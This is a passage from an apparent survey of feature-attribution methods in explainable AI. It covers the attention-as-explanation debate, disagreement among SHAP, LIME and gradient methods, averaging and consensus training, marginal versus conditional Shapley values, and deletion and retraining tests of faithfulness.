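Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but disputed the ones with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the parameters that normally compute them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, which the existence of another doesn't rule out. This argument also weakens the correlation test they had accepted,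 because if a prediction can have several legitimate explanations, attention can differ from gradients without being wrong.

Another test they proposed was to train a model with equal attention weights. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, this reduced the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.942 to 0.934. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations between attention and gradients, 0.08 and 0.13, on this data set. The correlations may have been low because attention made little difference to the model's performance there.

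In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the BiLSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler network that reads each word separately. On IMDb film reviews, the simpler network had an F1 score of 0.905 with these weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored 0.700 with alternative weights from a model that they had trained to attend differently. The alternative weights did as well as the original ones on only one of the four data sets, which concerned types of anaemia. The original weights therefore usually carried information about which words help predict the outcome, but this doesn't establish which words the BiLSTM itself relied on.

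Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the need for the debate, since attribution methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance. They tested whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in the model and reliance on it, and still concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. Their result concerns usefulness to people, so it doesn't contradict the idea that agreement is evidence of faithfulness, but it suggests that an explanation can correlate well with feature importance without being useful to people.

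### Three objections to judging explanations by agreement

Other researchers began to treat agreement between explanations as a measure of quality, which Neely and colleagues call "agreement as evaluation". They cite Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who changed a BiLSTM so that its attention weights correlated better with Integrated Gradients and presented the stronger correlation as evidence of greater faithfulness. Neely and colleagues object to this practice on three grounds.

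The established methods would fail the same test on DistilBERT, where they correlate poorly with one another. *Order in the Court* adds that if the test were valid, at most one of these methods could be close to the ideal.

This objection has less force for the kind of model that Jain and Wallace studied. On the BiLSTM trained on SST-2, the five attribution methods had correlations of 0.44 to 0.97 with one another, but only 0.11 to 0.14 with attention. *Order in the Court* reports that this model's accuracy was 82.3% with equal attention weights, instead of 82.6%. The low agreement therefore seems to have been a correct sign that the attention weights mattered little.

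The same reading doesn't work for DistilBERT on MNLI. Making the attention weights equal reduced accuracy from 77.9% to 59.9%, so attention clearly mattered. Yet the attention-based scores had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.27 with the attribution methods.

Neely and colleagues also object that explanations that look similar can have a very low rank correlation, as in the film-review sentence with an average tau of 0.01. For example, two methods might put the same word first in a 20-word sentence and rank the other 19 at random. They are certain to agree on only the 19 of 190 word pairs that include the top word, and agreements and disagreements on the other pairs cancel out on average, so tau averages 0.10.

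This objection applies more to tau than to agreement itself, and comparing only the top few words would avoid much of the problem. Neely and colleagues reply that it is hard to choose the number of words systematically across models and tasks.

Their remaining objection is that the test assumes a single ideal ranking, and no one has shown that there is one. They ask, for example, which of two words is more important if the words contradict each other. The three-feature model supports their objection. Occlusion gives (3, 3, 2) and Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 2). Both are exact, but their Pearson correlation is −1, so a test that required a positive correlation would reject one of two correct calculations.

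In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention-based explanations, but they still find it informative about how methods relate to each other. For instance, the low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP shows that users can't treat them as interchangeable just because both have SHAP in their names.

### Agreement as a sign of robustness

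In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim than earlier work. Their interface shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores side by side for one random forest, along with rules extracted from its trees. They treat agreement as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. They warn that agreement doesn't make the model correct, fair or causally valid.

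In Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' example with the German Credit data, all three attribution methods indicated that having less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings pushed the model towards predicting a bad credit risk. Many of the extracted rules also used this category. For applicants' other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed but the rules indicated the opposite effect, so a user who compared only the attribution methods would have missed the conflict. The researchers advise caution about that feature.

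These comparisons are harder to interpret than they look. The rule display counts the rules that mention a range of values, and it counts a rule equally whether it applies to many applicants or hardly any, so a conflict between rules and scores may come from the counting method. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with LIME would be. Users also have to judge agreement by eye, because the interface provides neither a coefficient nor the level expected by chance.

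Three experts tried the interface on weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving the prediction and that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) explain neural networks that classify EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They apply six attribution methods, average each method's scores over many recordings, and calculate the mean Spearman correlation between methods as a supplementary measure of robustness. When the methods differ, they use tests of faithfulness to decide which one to recommend.

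One network, CBraMod, distinguished healthy people from patients with depression. For 100 recordings from healthy people, five of the methods each had an average correlation of about 0.70 with the other methods, and Grad-CAM had −0.36. These figures imply that the five methods had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, while the average for all six was 0.53. By the single number that Ma and Wang propose, the methods would therefore appear to agree moderately, even though five agreed almost completely and Grad-CAM was an outlier.

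In this case, the majority did better on the faithfulness test. Ma and Wang masked each electrode's signal, measured the drop in the model's output, and correlated the drops with each method's scores. The correlations were 0.95 to 0.98 for the five methods in the majority and −0.34 for Grad-CAM. But masking one electrode at a time is a form of occlusion, so the test is not fully independent of the attribution methods.

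### Averaging several explanations

If users need one answer, combining the explanations is the simplest way to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* cites earlier work that does this, including *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-Based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), and says that combining the scores improved measures such as stability and pairwise rank agreement.

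The simplest version that Pirie and colleagues describe converts each method's scores to ranks and averages the ranks. Their own framework, AGREE, gives more weight to methods that agree with the others:

1. Convert each method's scores to ranks.
2. Measure how well each pair of methods agrees on the case in question.
3. Average each method's agreement with the others to get its confidence score.
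4. Average the ranks, with each method weighted by its confidence score.

For step 2, AGREE can use an overlap measure, such as the share of top features in common, or what the paper calls case alignment. Case alignment finds the cases whose explanations under one method are most similar to the current case's explanation, then checks whether their explanations are also similar under the other method.

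Pirie and colleagues tested the combined explanations on neural networks trained on eight data sets. They used the combined scores as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor, which predicts each outcome from the five most similar cases. The weights determine how much each feature counts towards similarity, so good weights should keep the predictor accurate. For global explanations, AGREE did not significantly improve on a plain average of ranks. For local explanations, it matched or beat the plain average on seven of the eight data sets. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often AGREE's extra weighting helped.

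The test also measures whether the weights suit the data, not whether they describe the neural network. If a lender's model uses only monthly income, the nearest-neighbour predictor will do equally well with an explanation that gives the weight to annual income instead, because the two columns contain the same information.

In the three-feature model, averaging the occlusion scores (3, 3, 2) and the Shapley values (1.5, 1.5, 2) gives (2.25, 2.25, 2). A user who wants to know how much the output would fall without x₁ needs 3, and one who wants its Shapley share of the total needs 1.5, so the average of 2.25 is wrong for both. The averaged scores also sum to 6.5 instead of 5, so they aren't shares of the output. LIME would give the same scores with a neighbourhood width of about 0.95, so they do describe an effect of some kind, but no one chose that width for a reason.

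The result also depends on whether we average scores or ranks. Averaging the scores puts x₁ and x₂ ahead of x₃. If tied features share their average rank, the ranks are (1.5, 1.5, 3) for occlusion and (2.5, 2.5, 1) for Shapley values, so all three features tie with an average rank of 2.

Adding methods can change the answer again. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients also give (1.5, 1.5, 2) here, so including them changes the average scores to (1.875, 1.875, 2) and puts x₃ first, even though they add no information about the model. Weighting methods by how well they agree with the others makes this worse, because three methods that give the same scores raise one another's weight.

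Defenders of averaging can reply that it reduces noise when the methods estimate the same quantity. If m such methods have independent errors of variance s², their average has an error variance of s²/m. We saw that estimating the Shapley values from 10 random orders puts x₁ or x₂ wrongly ahead of x₃ in 34% of runs. Averaging five such estimates reduces this to about 1.5%.

That improvement doesn't require different methods, because a single run with 50 orders would do just as well. Combining methods is more useful when each has a different source of error, as with two approximations of SHAP that use different calculations. Even then, if the two methods have independent errors that average zero, their plain average beats the better method only when the worse method's error variance is less than three times the better one's. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the methods share.

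Averaging can also help a user who doesn't know which method fits the question. In the three-feature model, the squared distance between the occlusion scores and the Shapley values is 4.5. Someone who picks one of the two at random has an expected squared error of 2.25, whichever is right. The average has a squared error of 1.125 in either case. But a user who knows whether they want a share of the output or the effect of removing a feature can choose the matching method and have no error.

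A more cautious approach is to report only what the methods agree on. Pirie and colleagues describe earlier work by Roy and colleagues that marks top features in green where LIME and SHAP agree on the sign and in red where they don't. Pirie and colleagues criticise this approach for not resolving the disagreements. In the three-feature model, however, it would correctly show that all three features raised the output, without introducing a compromise figure for how much each one raised it.

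### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Instead of combining explanations afterwards, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes changing the model. A neural network normally learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, which measures its prediction errors. The proposed method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), adds a reward for agreement between two explanation methods. In effect, training minimises

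L = (1 − λ) · prediction loss − λ · [μ · Spearman + (1 − μ) · Pearson]

The two correlations compare the methods' scores for each training case. A higher λ puts more emphasis on agreement, and μ sets the balance between ranks and raw scores. The paper prints a plus sign before the agreement term, which would reward disagreement, but the description makes clear that the term is meant to reward agreement. Exact ranks change in jumps and give no useful gradient for training, so the researchers replace them with a smooth approximation.

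They trained for agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The easiest way to make these two agree is to make the model more linear, and models trained with a higher λ were closer to linear. Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though, because penalising large weights also made the models more linear but hardly improved agreement.

The experiments used small neural networks on three data sets with six or seven features each. The table shows test accuracy with μ = 0.75, the setting used in most experiments.

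| Data set | Linear model | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 | Network, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

At λ = 0.5, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. Under the paper's criterion, a loss is acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, which would be easier to explain. By that standard, the loss on California Housing was substantial, because it removed about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. When the reward used only the Pearson correlation (μ = 0), accuracy on this data set fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

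Agreement improved on new data, even between methods that were not used in training. On California Housing, pairwise rank agreement between the two training methods rose from 87% to 96%. Between SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the chance level of 50%, to 79%. Agreement between LIME and SHAP also increased with λ on all three data sets. The increases for methods not used in training are better evidence than the increase for the training pair, because the loss directly rewarded agreement between that pair.

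The researchers also checked whether the methods had come to agree on meaningless explanations. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature appeared in a method's top five. On Bank Marketing and Electricity, this rate did not rise for any of the six methods after consensus training, and SmoothGrad's rate on Bank Marketing fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. On California Housing, the rate rose for five of the six methods, mostly by small amounts, but SHAP's went from 8.7% to 20.4%. The paper reports no systematic deterioration, which is fair for the three data sets together, though the SHAP result is worth investigating further.

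In the three-feature model, the reward would encourage a change to the function itself. At (1, 1, 1), the gradient is (3, 3, 2) and Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, 1.5, 2), so both correlations are −1. One way to raise them to 1 is to reduce the coefficient of x₁·x₂ from 3 to 1.9. The gradient becomes (1.9, 1.9, 2) and Integrated Gradients gives (0.95, 0.95, 2), so both methods rank x₃ first. Their scores for x₁ and x₂ still differ by a factor of two, because correlation doesn't require equal scores. The new model's output at (1, 1, 1) is 3.9. If the true outcome is 5, the change that produced this agreement also introduced an error of 1.1.

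Consensus training can't settle which explanation of an existing model was right, because it produces a different model for the methods to explain. The paper says that more agreement doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, and it doesn't test whether people make better judgements with the new models. A lender could use the method before putting a credit model into service, so that later explanations conflict less often. But an applicant whom an earlier model had already refused would still need an explanation of that model.

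## The view that the methods answer different questions

People who use averaging or consensus training treat disagreement between explanations as a fault to remove, but many researchers think much of it comes from differences in how the methods are defined. In the loan case, for example, the two lists of reasons differed without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, which compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues want people to treat disagreement as a source of insight into the model, not as a weakness.

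Changing the settings of a single method can also change the question it answers. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies methods such as occlusion on a model that detects floods in radar images. According to the paper, a constant baseline gives low scores to regions that already have the baseline's value, even if they are important. For example, calm water usually looks dark in radar images, so covering it with black changes little. The paper argues that different baselines can reveal complementary aspects of what a model has learned.

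### Fitting a simple function in different places

LIME fits a linear model to the black box around one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that the same description covers seven other methods. Each perturbs the input x at random and looks for the simple function g that best matches the model f on the perturbed inputs:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)

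Here ξ is the random perturbation, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f. All eight methods use a linear g, whose coefficients are the feature scores, so they differ only in neighbourhood and loss.

| Method | Perturbation | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients |
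| Gradient | Adds noise of almost no width | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the whole input by a number very close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Switches features off, favouring variants close to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Outputs |

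A model with one feature shows why the neighbourhood matters. Suppose f(x) = x² and we explain the output at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The gradient is 2, which corresponds to the line y = 2x − 1. Integrated Gradients gives 1, which corresponds to the line y = x. At x = 1.1, the model outputs 1.21, the gradient's line gives 1.2, and the Integrated Gradients line gives 1.1. At the baseline, the model outputs 0, the gradient's line gives −1, and the Integrated Gradients line gives 0.

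Han and colleagues generalise this in a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function of the simple kind can achieve over the whole input space. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For x² between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/8, with a worst error of 1/8, so every line is wrong by at least that much somewhere. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

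The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It sets no limit on how far away the bad neighbourhood is, so an explanation could still work well everywhere a particular user cares about. If the model is linear, d is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out.

Han and colleagues' rule for choosing a method is that it should recover the model exactly if the model itself belongs to the simple class. For a linear model with continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the model's coefficients, while the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, along with versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that leave out the multiplication. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values,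 so users would have to design a new one.

The rule favours one question over another. Suppose each recent credit inquiry adds 0.5 to a loan applicant's score and she has five of them. The coefficient, 0.5, is the effect of one more inquiry, and the product, 2.5, is the contribution of all five compared with none. Both are correct, and an applicant could reasonably ask for either. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, also use a linear model as their standard but reach the opposite conclusion. They say an ideal method's scores should be proportional to the coefficient times the value, so they consider plain gradients unsuitable for measuring contributions.

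In an experiment by Han and colleagues, the methods that did best depended on how the test perturbed the features. They explained 100 life expectancy predictions from a neural network, then changed the features that each method ranked lowest to see whether the prediction stayed the same. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

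### What the scores measure in neural networks

Koenen and Wright sort methods for neural networks into four groups by what they measure. In one of their examples, a feature has a coefficient of 1 and an average value of 2. The last column gives the feature's score when its value is also 2, assuming the network has learned the coefficient perfectly.

| Methods | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
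| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Sensitivity of the output to the feature | 1 |
| Gradient times input, LRP | Contribution compared with zero or another built-in reference | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution compared with a baseline that the user chooses | 2 with a zero baseline, 0 with the average as baseline |
| Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP | Contribution compared with the average prediction | 0 |

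How a modeller prepares the data can change these comparisons even when the explanation method stays the same. Koenen and Wright generated outcomes from 12 features whose effects add up, and trained neural networks on the data. For each feature, they correlated the scores with the true effects over 1,000 test cases, and repeated every setting 200 times.

Most methods tracked the true effects closely when each continuous feature was standardised to have a mean of 0, which makes a baseline of zero the same as the average. When the features were left unscaled, or only divided by their largest absolute value, methods with a zero baseline did worse, especially if the effects were nonlinear. Using the average as the baseline fixed the problem for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Numbering the categories of a categorical feature caused similar trouble, but giving each category its own on/off column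 did not.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed to track contributions regardless of the preparation. But when only ten of 20 features affected the outcome, the plain gradient separated those ten from the rest almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features. A method that fails to track contributions can therefore still be among the best at identifying which features affect the outcome.

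Koenen and Wright say that these results contradict the disagreement problem and that different baselines are its main cause. The first claim is too strong, because they compared each feature's scores across cases, while studies of disagreement usually compare features within one case. Suppose that a model outputs x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2. For the input (1, 2), the scores are (1, 2) with a baseline of zero and (1, 0) with a baseline of the averages. Each feature's scores under the two baselines differ by a constant, so their correlation across cases is 1, but the ranking of the two features for this input reverses.

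The claim about baselines fits the simulations, but those had no interactions or correlated features. In the three-feature model, methods with the same baseline can still disagree about an interaction. The claim may therefore not hold for models where features interact.

### Marginal and conditional values

To compute Shapley values, the value function v(S) has to fill in the features that are not in S, the set of known ones. There are two common ways to do this:

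- The marginal value function draws them from the data without regard to the known features: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two are the same if the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. We want to explain the input (1, 1).

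| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal function, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or last and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0). Under the conditional function, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging the two orders gives (0.25, 0.25). Both pairs sum to 0.5, the difference between this output and the average output.

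The marginal values describe what the model uses, while the conditional values describe what each feature reveals about the output. x₂ reveals as much as x₁. In the earlier example, the model reads only monthly income, but someone who knew only an applicant's annual income could predict its output perfectly.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal function is the right one. A program's inputs cause its output, so we can ask what happens if we change one input and hold the others fixed, however the inputs are related in the outside world. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with conditional values and treat marginal ones as an approximation, and researchers who worked to approximate the conditional values better were making SHAP worse.

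Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, agrees and gives a formula for a linear model with two standardised features whose correlation is ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores feature 1, β₁ = 0, but the feature's conditional score is still ρβ₂x₁/2. In the duplicated-feature example, if x₂ matched x₁ in only 75% of cases, the correlation would be 0.5 and the scores would be (0.375, 0.125). Rozenfeld considers conditional values fundamentally flawed because they treat the correlation as if each feature caused the other. This objection is a good reason not to read conditional values as effects of changing an input. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what can be inferred about the output from a feature, since that question isn't causal.

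In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. They recommend marginal values for a refused loan applicant. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loan data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. However, the test favours this ranking by design, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting it to its average.

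Chen and colleagues' example in favour of conditional values comes from cancer research, where biologists want to find genes that affect a drug response and don't care about a particular model. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep only one of several correlated genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values because they spread credit to genes that the model had dropped. Chen and colleagues also found that a different penalty could make the model itself spread credit among correlated genes, so a biologist could keep marginal values and change the model instead.

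Conditional values may also reveal that a model relies indirectly on a feature that isn't one of its inputs. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and the conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which wasn't in the model. An auditor could check a credit model for indirect reliance on race in the same way, but Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks, such as correlations, can also find proxies.

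*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values a catch-22. Conditional values require a further model of how the features are related, while marginal values require running the model on unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence, but regards this as a practical problem that modellers can often reduce.

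Suppose we replace the model x₁ with x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). The two models give the same output for every case in the data because x₁ always equals x₂. The conditional values are still (0.25, 0.25), but the marginal values change from (0.5, 0) to (5.5, −5). The new marginal values correctly describe what the model does when the two inputs differ, which would matter if a clerk mistyped one of them, but they are misleading as an explanation of why this applicant got this prediction.

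*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using knowledge of how the features cause one another. In the duplicated-feature example, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and the scores are (0.5, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ also sets x₁, and the scores are (0.25, 0.25). The paper also discusses asymmetric values, which count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, these are (0, 0.5). The model is the same in all these cases, so the user has to supply and defend the causal assumption.

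### Finding regions where explanations agree

If disagreement comes from interactions and dependence between features, it should shrink in parts of the data where both are weak. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to divide the data into regions where explanations agree. Unlike consensus training, the method leaves the model unchanged.

One of their examples is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the score of x₁ depends on how much of the interaction term 3x₁x₂ the method assigns to it.

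| Score of x₁ | All data | Only cases with x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure effect (adding x₁ when nothing else is known) | 0 | 3 |
| Partial effect (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Full effect (adding x₁ when everything else is known) | 3 | 3 |

Dependence works in a similar way. In the same example, x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is 1, so the marginal and conditional scores of x₄ differ. The two scores agree once we look separately at cases with x₃ = 1 and x₃ = −1.

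GRANITE finds such regions by growing a decision tree:

1. Choose two kinds of explanation that differ in how they treat either interactions or dependence.
2. Consider splitting the data at various values of each feature.
3. For each possible split, compute both explanations within each half and measure how much they still differ.
4. Keep the split that reduces the difference most, and repeat within each half until the tree reaches its maximum depth or the regions become too small.
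5. Undo splits that achieved too little.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, with ten features describing the time and the weather. GRANITE compared full and pure effects for individual predictions and found three regions based on the hour and whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, a difference that a single average curve for the hour would hide.

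The table shows the disagreement remaining on test data for a boosted decision tree model, as a percentage of the disagreement without any splits. A tree of depth 3 can have up to eight regions.

| Source of disagreement | Explanations | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Local | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions | Global | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Dependence | Local | 36% | 16% | 11% |
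| Dependence | Global | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The results for a neural network and a random forest were similar. They support the claim that interactions and dependence cause these disagreements, since separating the cases by the features involved removed most of the difference. But some of the reduction may come from splitting itself, because features vary less in a smaller region and all the scores tend to shrink. In a region of identical cases, every score would be 0. The percentages don't show how large the remaining disagreement is relative to the scores in each region.

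A regional explanation also answers a new question. In the region where x₂ = 1, x₂ never varies, so every method gives it a score of 0, even though it matters in the full model. An explanation for rush hour on a working day compares that hour with others in its region, not with all hours. Users therefore need to read the region's definition as part of the explanation. Herbinger and colleagues add that smooth effects may need many regions, which makes the result harder to understand, and that full agreement may also take many splits.

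### Checking whether a disagreement is substantive

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for two methods that disagree:

1. Check that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. One method may explain a probability and the other a raw score, or one may score pixels and the other regions.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's sampling or numerical error by comparing it with a run that uses far more computation.
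4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks find no difference that could explain it.

For tabular data, they suggest reporting marginal TreeSHAP values by default and discussing conditional values when features have a meaningful structural relationship. They consider a Shapley value underdetermined if it is reported without its value function.

The protocol should also check whether each method gives a pure, partial or full effect, as in GRANITE. In the three-feature model, occlusion and Shapley values use the same output, features, value function and baseline, and neither has sampling error. Without this check, their disagreement would count as substantive, although it comes only from how they divide the joint effect.

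Sarpong and Commey also claim more broadly that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model, which is too strong. If occlusion and Shapley values differ for the same baseline, the model must contain an interaction, which is how the auditor in the loan case could tell that the score wasn't additive. If marginal and conditional values differ, some features must be dependent and the model must treat them differently from how the data would suggest. We can therefore learn about a model from disagreement between methods with different definitions, as long as we know the definitions.

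### Limits of the view

Different definitions don't explain every disagreement between methods. Koenen and Wright found only minor differences between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on a small network, but the two methods' attributions barely agreed in Neely and colleagues' tests on DistilBERT. Unless the methods used different baselines in those tests, saying that they answer different questions would excuse a large error in at least one of them.

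The view also gives users no way to decide which question to ask. Han and colleagues can identify the best method once someone has chosen a neighbourhood, but they leave that choice to the context. In the loan case, the American rule about factors actually scored is a reason against using conditional values, because they can give weight to a factor that the model doesn't use. But the rule doesn't determine which of the two lists gives the main reasons. Lenders should choose the question before seeing the answers, because otherwise they still have the freedom that worried the advocates of agreement.

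Some methods may not answer any useful question. Any procedure, even one that produces random numbers, answers the question of what it computes, so defenders of a method need to state its question in terms that someone could understand without knowing the method. This is easy for occlusion, which measures how much the output changes when one feature is set to its baseline value. It is much harder for the version of LRP that weights positive and negative contributions differently. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, that version's scores for nonlinear effects were little better than guesses.

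*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) objects more generally that, for complex models, a single local explanation gives no tangible information about the decision function unless we also know that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. For instance, a gradient of 3 at one input is compatible with almost any behaviour a short distance away. The paper also expresses doubt that local explanations in their current form would be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act.

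The objection is strongest when a score is read as a general statement about the model, such as "income matters a lot for applicants like this one", but it seems too broad if applied to every use. Together with the prediction, an occlusion score gives the model's exact output for one other input, which may be all that an applicant with a misreported utilization figure needs. To learn how the model treats similar applicants, she would also need the information the paper calls for, such as evidence that the explanation stays the same for small changes in her application.

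## The view that explanations should be tested against the model

When two explanations of a prediction conflict, people can test them against the model. If one explanation attributes a loan refusal to high utilization and another gives utilization little weight, an auditor can change the utilization figure, run the model again and see how far the score moves. Many researchers would judge every explanation this way, by comparing it with the model's behaviour instead of with another explanation.

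On this view, proofs about a method's formal properties aren't enough either, and someone has to run the method on a particular model and check the result. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a map with the same score for every pixel satisfies several of the proposed axioms but doesn't show which pixels matter.

### Deleting and inserting features

The best-known check is the deletion test, which Samek and colleagues proposed for images in 2015:

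1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, a few at a time, and run the model after each step.
3. Average the model's outputs for the original class over all the steps. A lower average is better, because the output should fall quickly if these pixels matter.

In a variant that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, a higher average is better. Samek and colleagues found that LRP did better than gradient maps on the deletion test.

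Petsiuk and colleagues (2018) added the insertion test, which starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If the ranking is good, the model's output should rise quickly. They used both tests to support their own method, RISE, which scores image regions by running the model on thousands of randomly masked copies. RISE matched or beat the methods it was compared with, but it had an advantage because the tests also use masking.

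The three-feature model shows how much depends on the details. Occlusion ranks x₁ and x₂ ahead of x₃, and Shapley values put x₃ first.

| Features removed | Output, occlusion order (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Output, Shapley order (x₃, x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| One | 2 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

If we stop after one removal, the occlusion order wins, because the output has fallen to 2 instead of 3. After two removals the average output is 2 for the occlusion order and 1.5 for the Shapley order, so the Shapley order wins. The winner in this case depends on where the person running the test chooses to stop.

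Another common test changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drops in output with the attribution scores. In the three-feature model, these drops are the occlusion scores, so occlusion gets a correlation of 1 and the Shapley values get −1. This shows only that Shapley values don't measure the effect of single removals, which no one claims they do. Anyone testing explanations against the model's behaviour still has to decide which behaviour the explanations should describe.

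The usual objection to all these tests is that an image with pixels removed is unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's output may fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because the missing pixels mattered. One response is to remove fewer pixels, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) did in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, where they masked at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test for this reason. Another is to blur the pixels instead of replacing them, though blurring can preserve some of the information.

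A more thorough reply is to train the model on masked pictures too. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) did this with a network that identifies car models. A normally trained network was right on 87.1% of intact photographs but only 56.4% of masked ones. Adding masked pictures to the training and using a loss function that discourages overconfidence raised accuracy on masked photographs to 69.0%. The masked pictures therefore probably still contained information that the first network couldn't use, which supports the objection. The second network may also have learned to use clues from the shape of the masks.

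The objection is weaker for a table of loan data, because replacing an applicant's utilization with the average usually still leaves a plausible applicant.

### Retraining without the highest-scoring pixels

Hooker and colleagues (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with the problem of unfamiliar inputs:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the data set.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
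3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images.
4. Measure how much accuracy falls. A larger fall is better, because it suggests that the method found the informative pixels.

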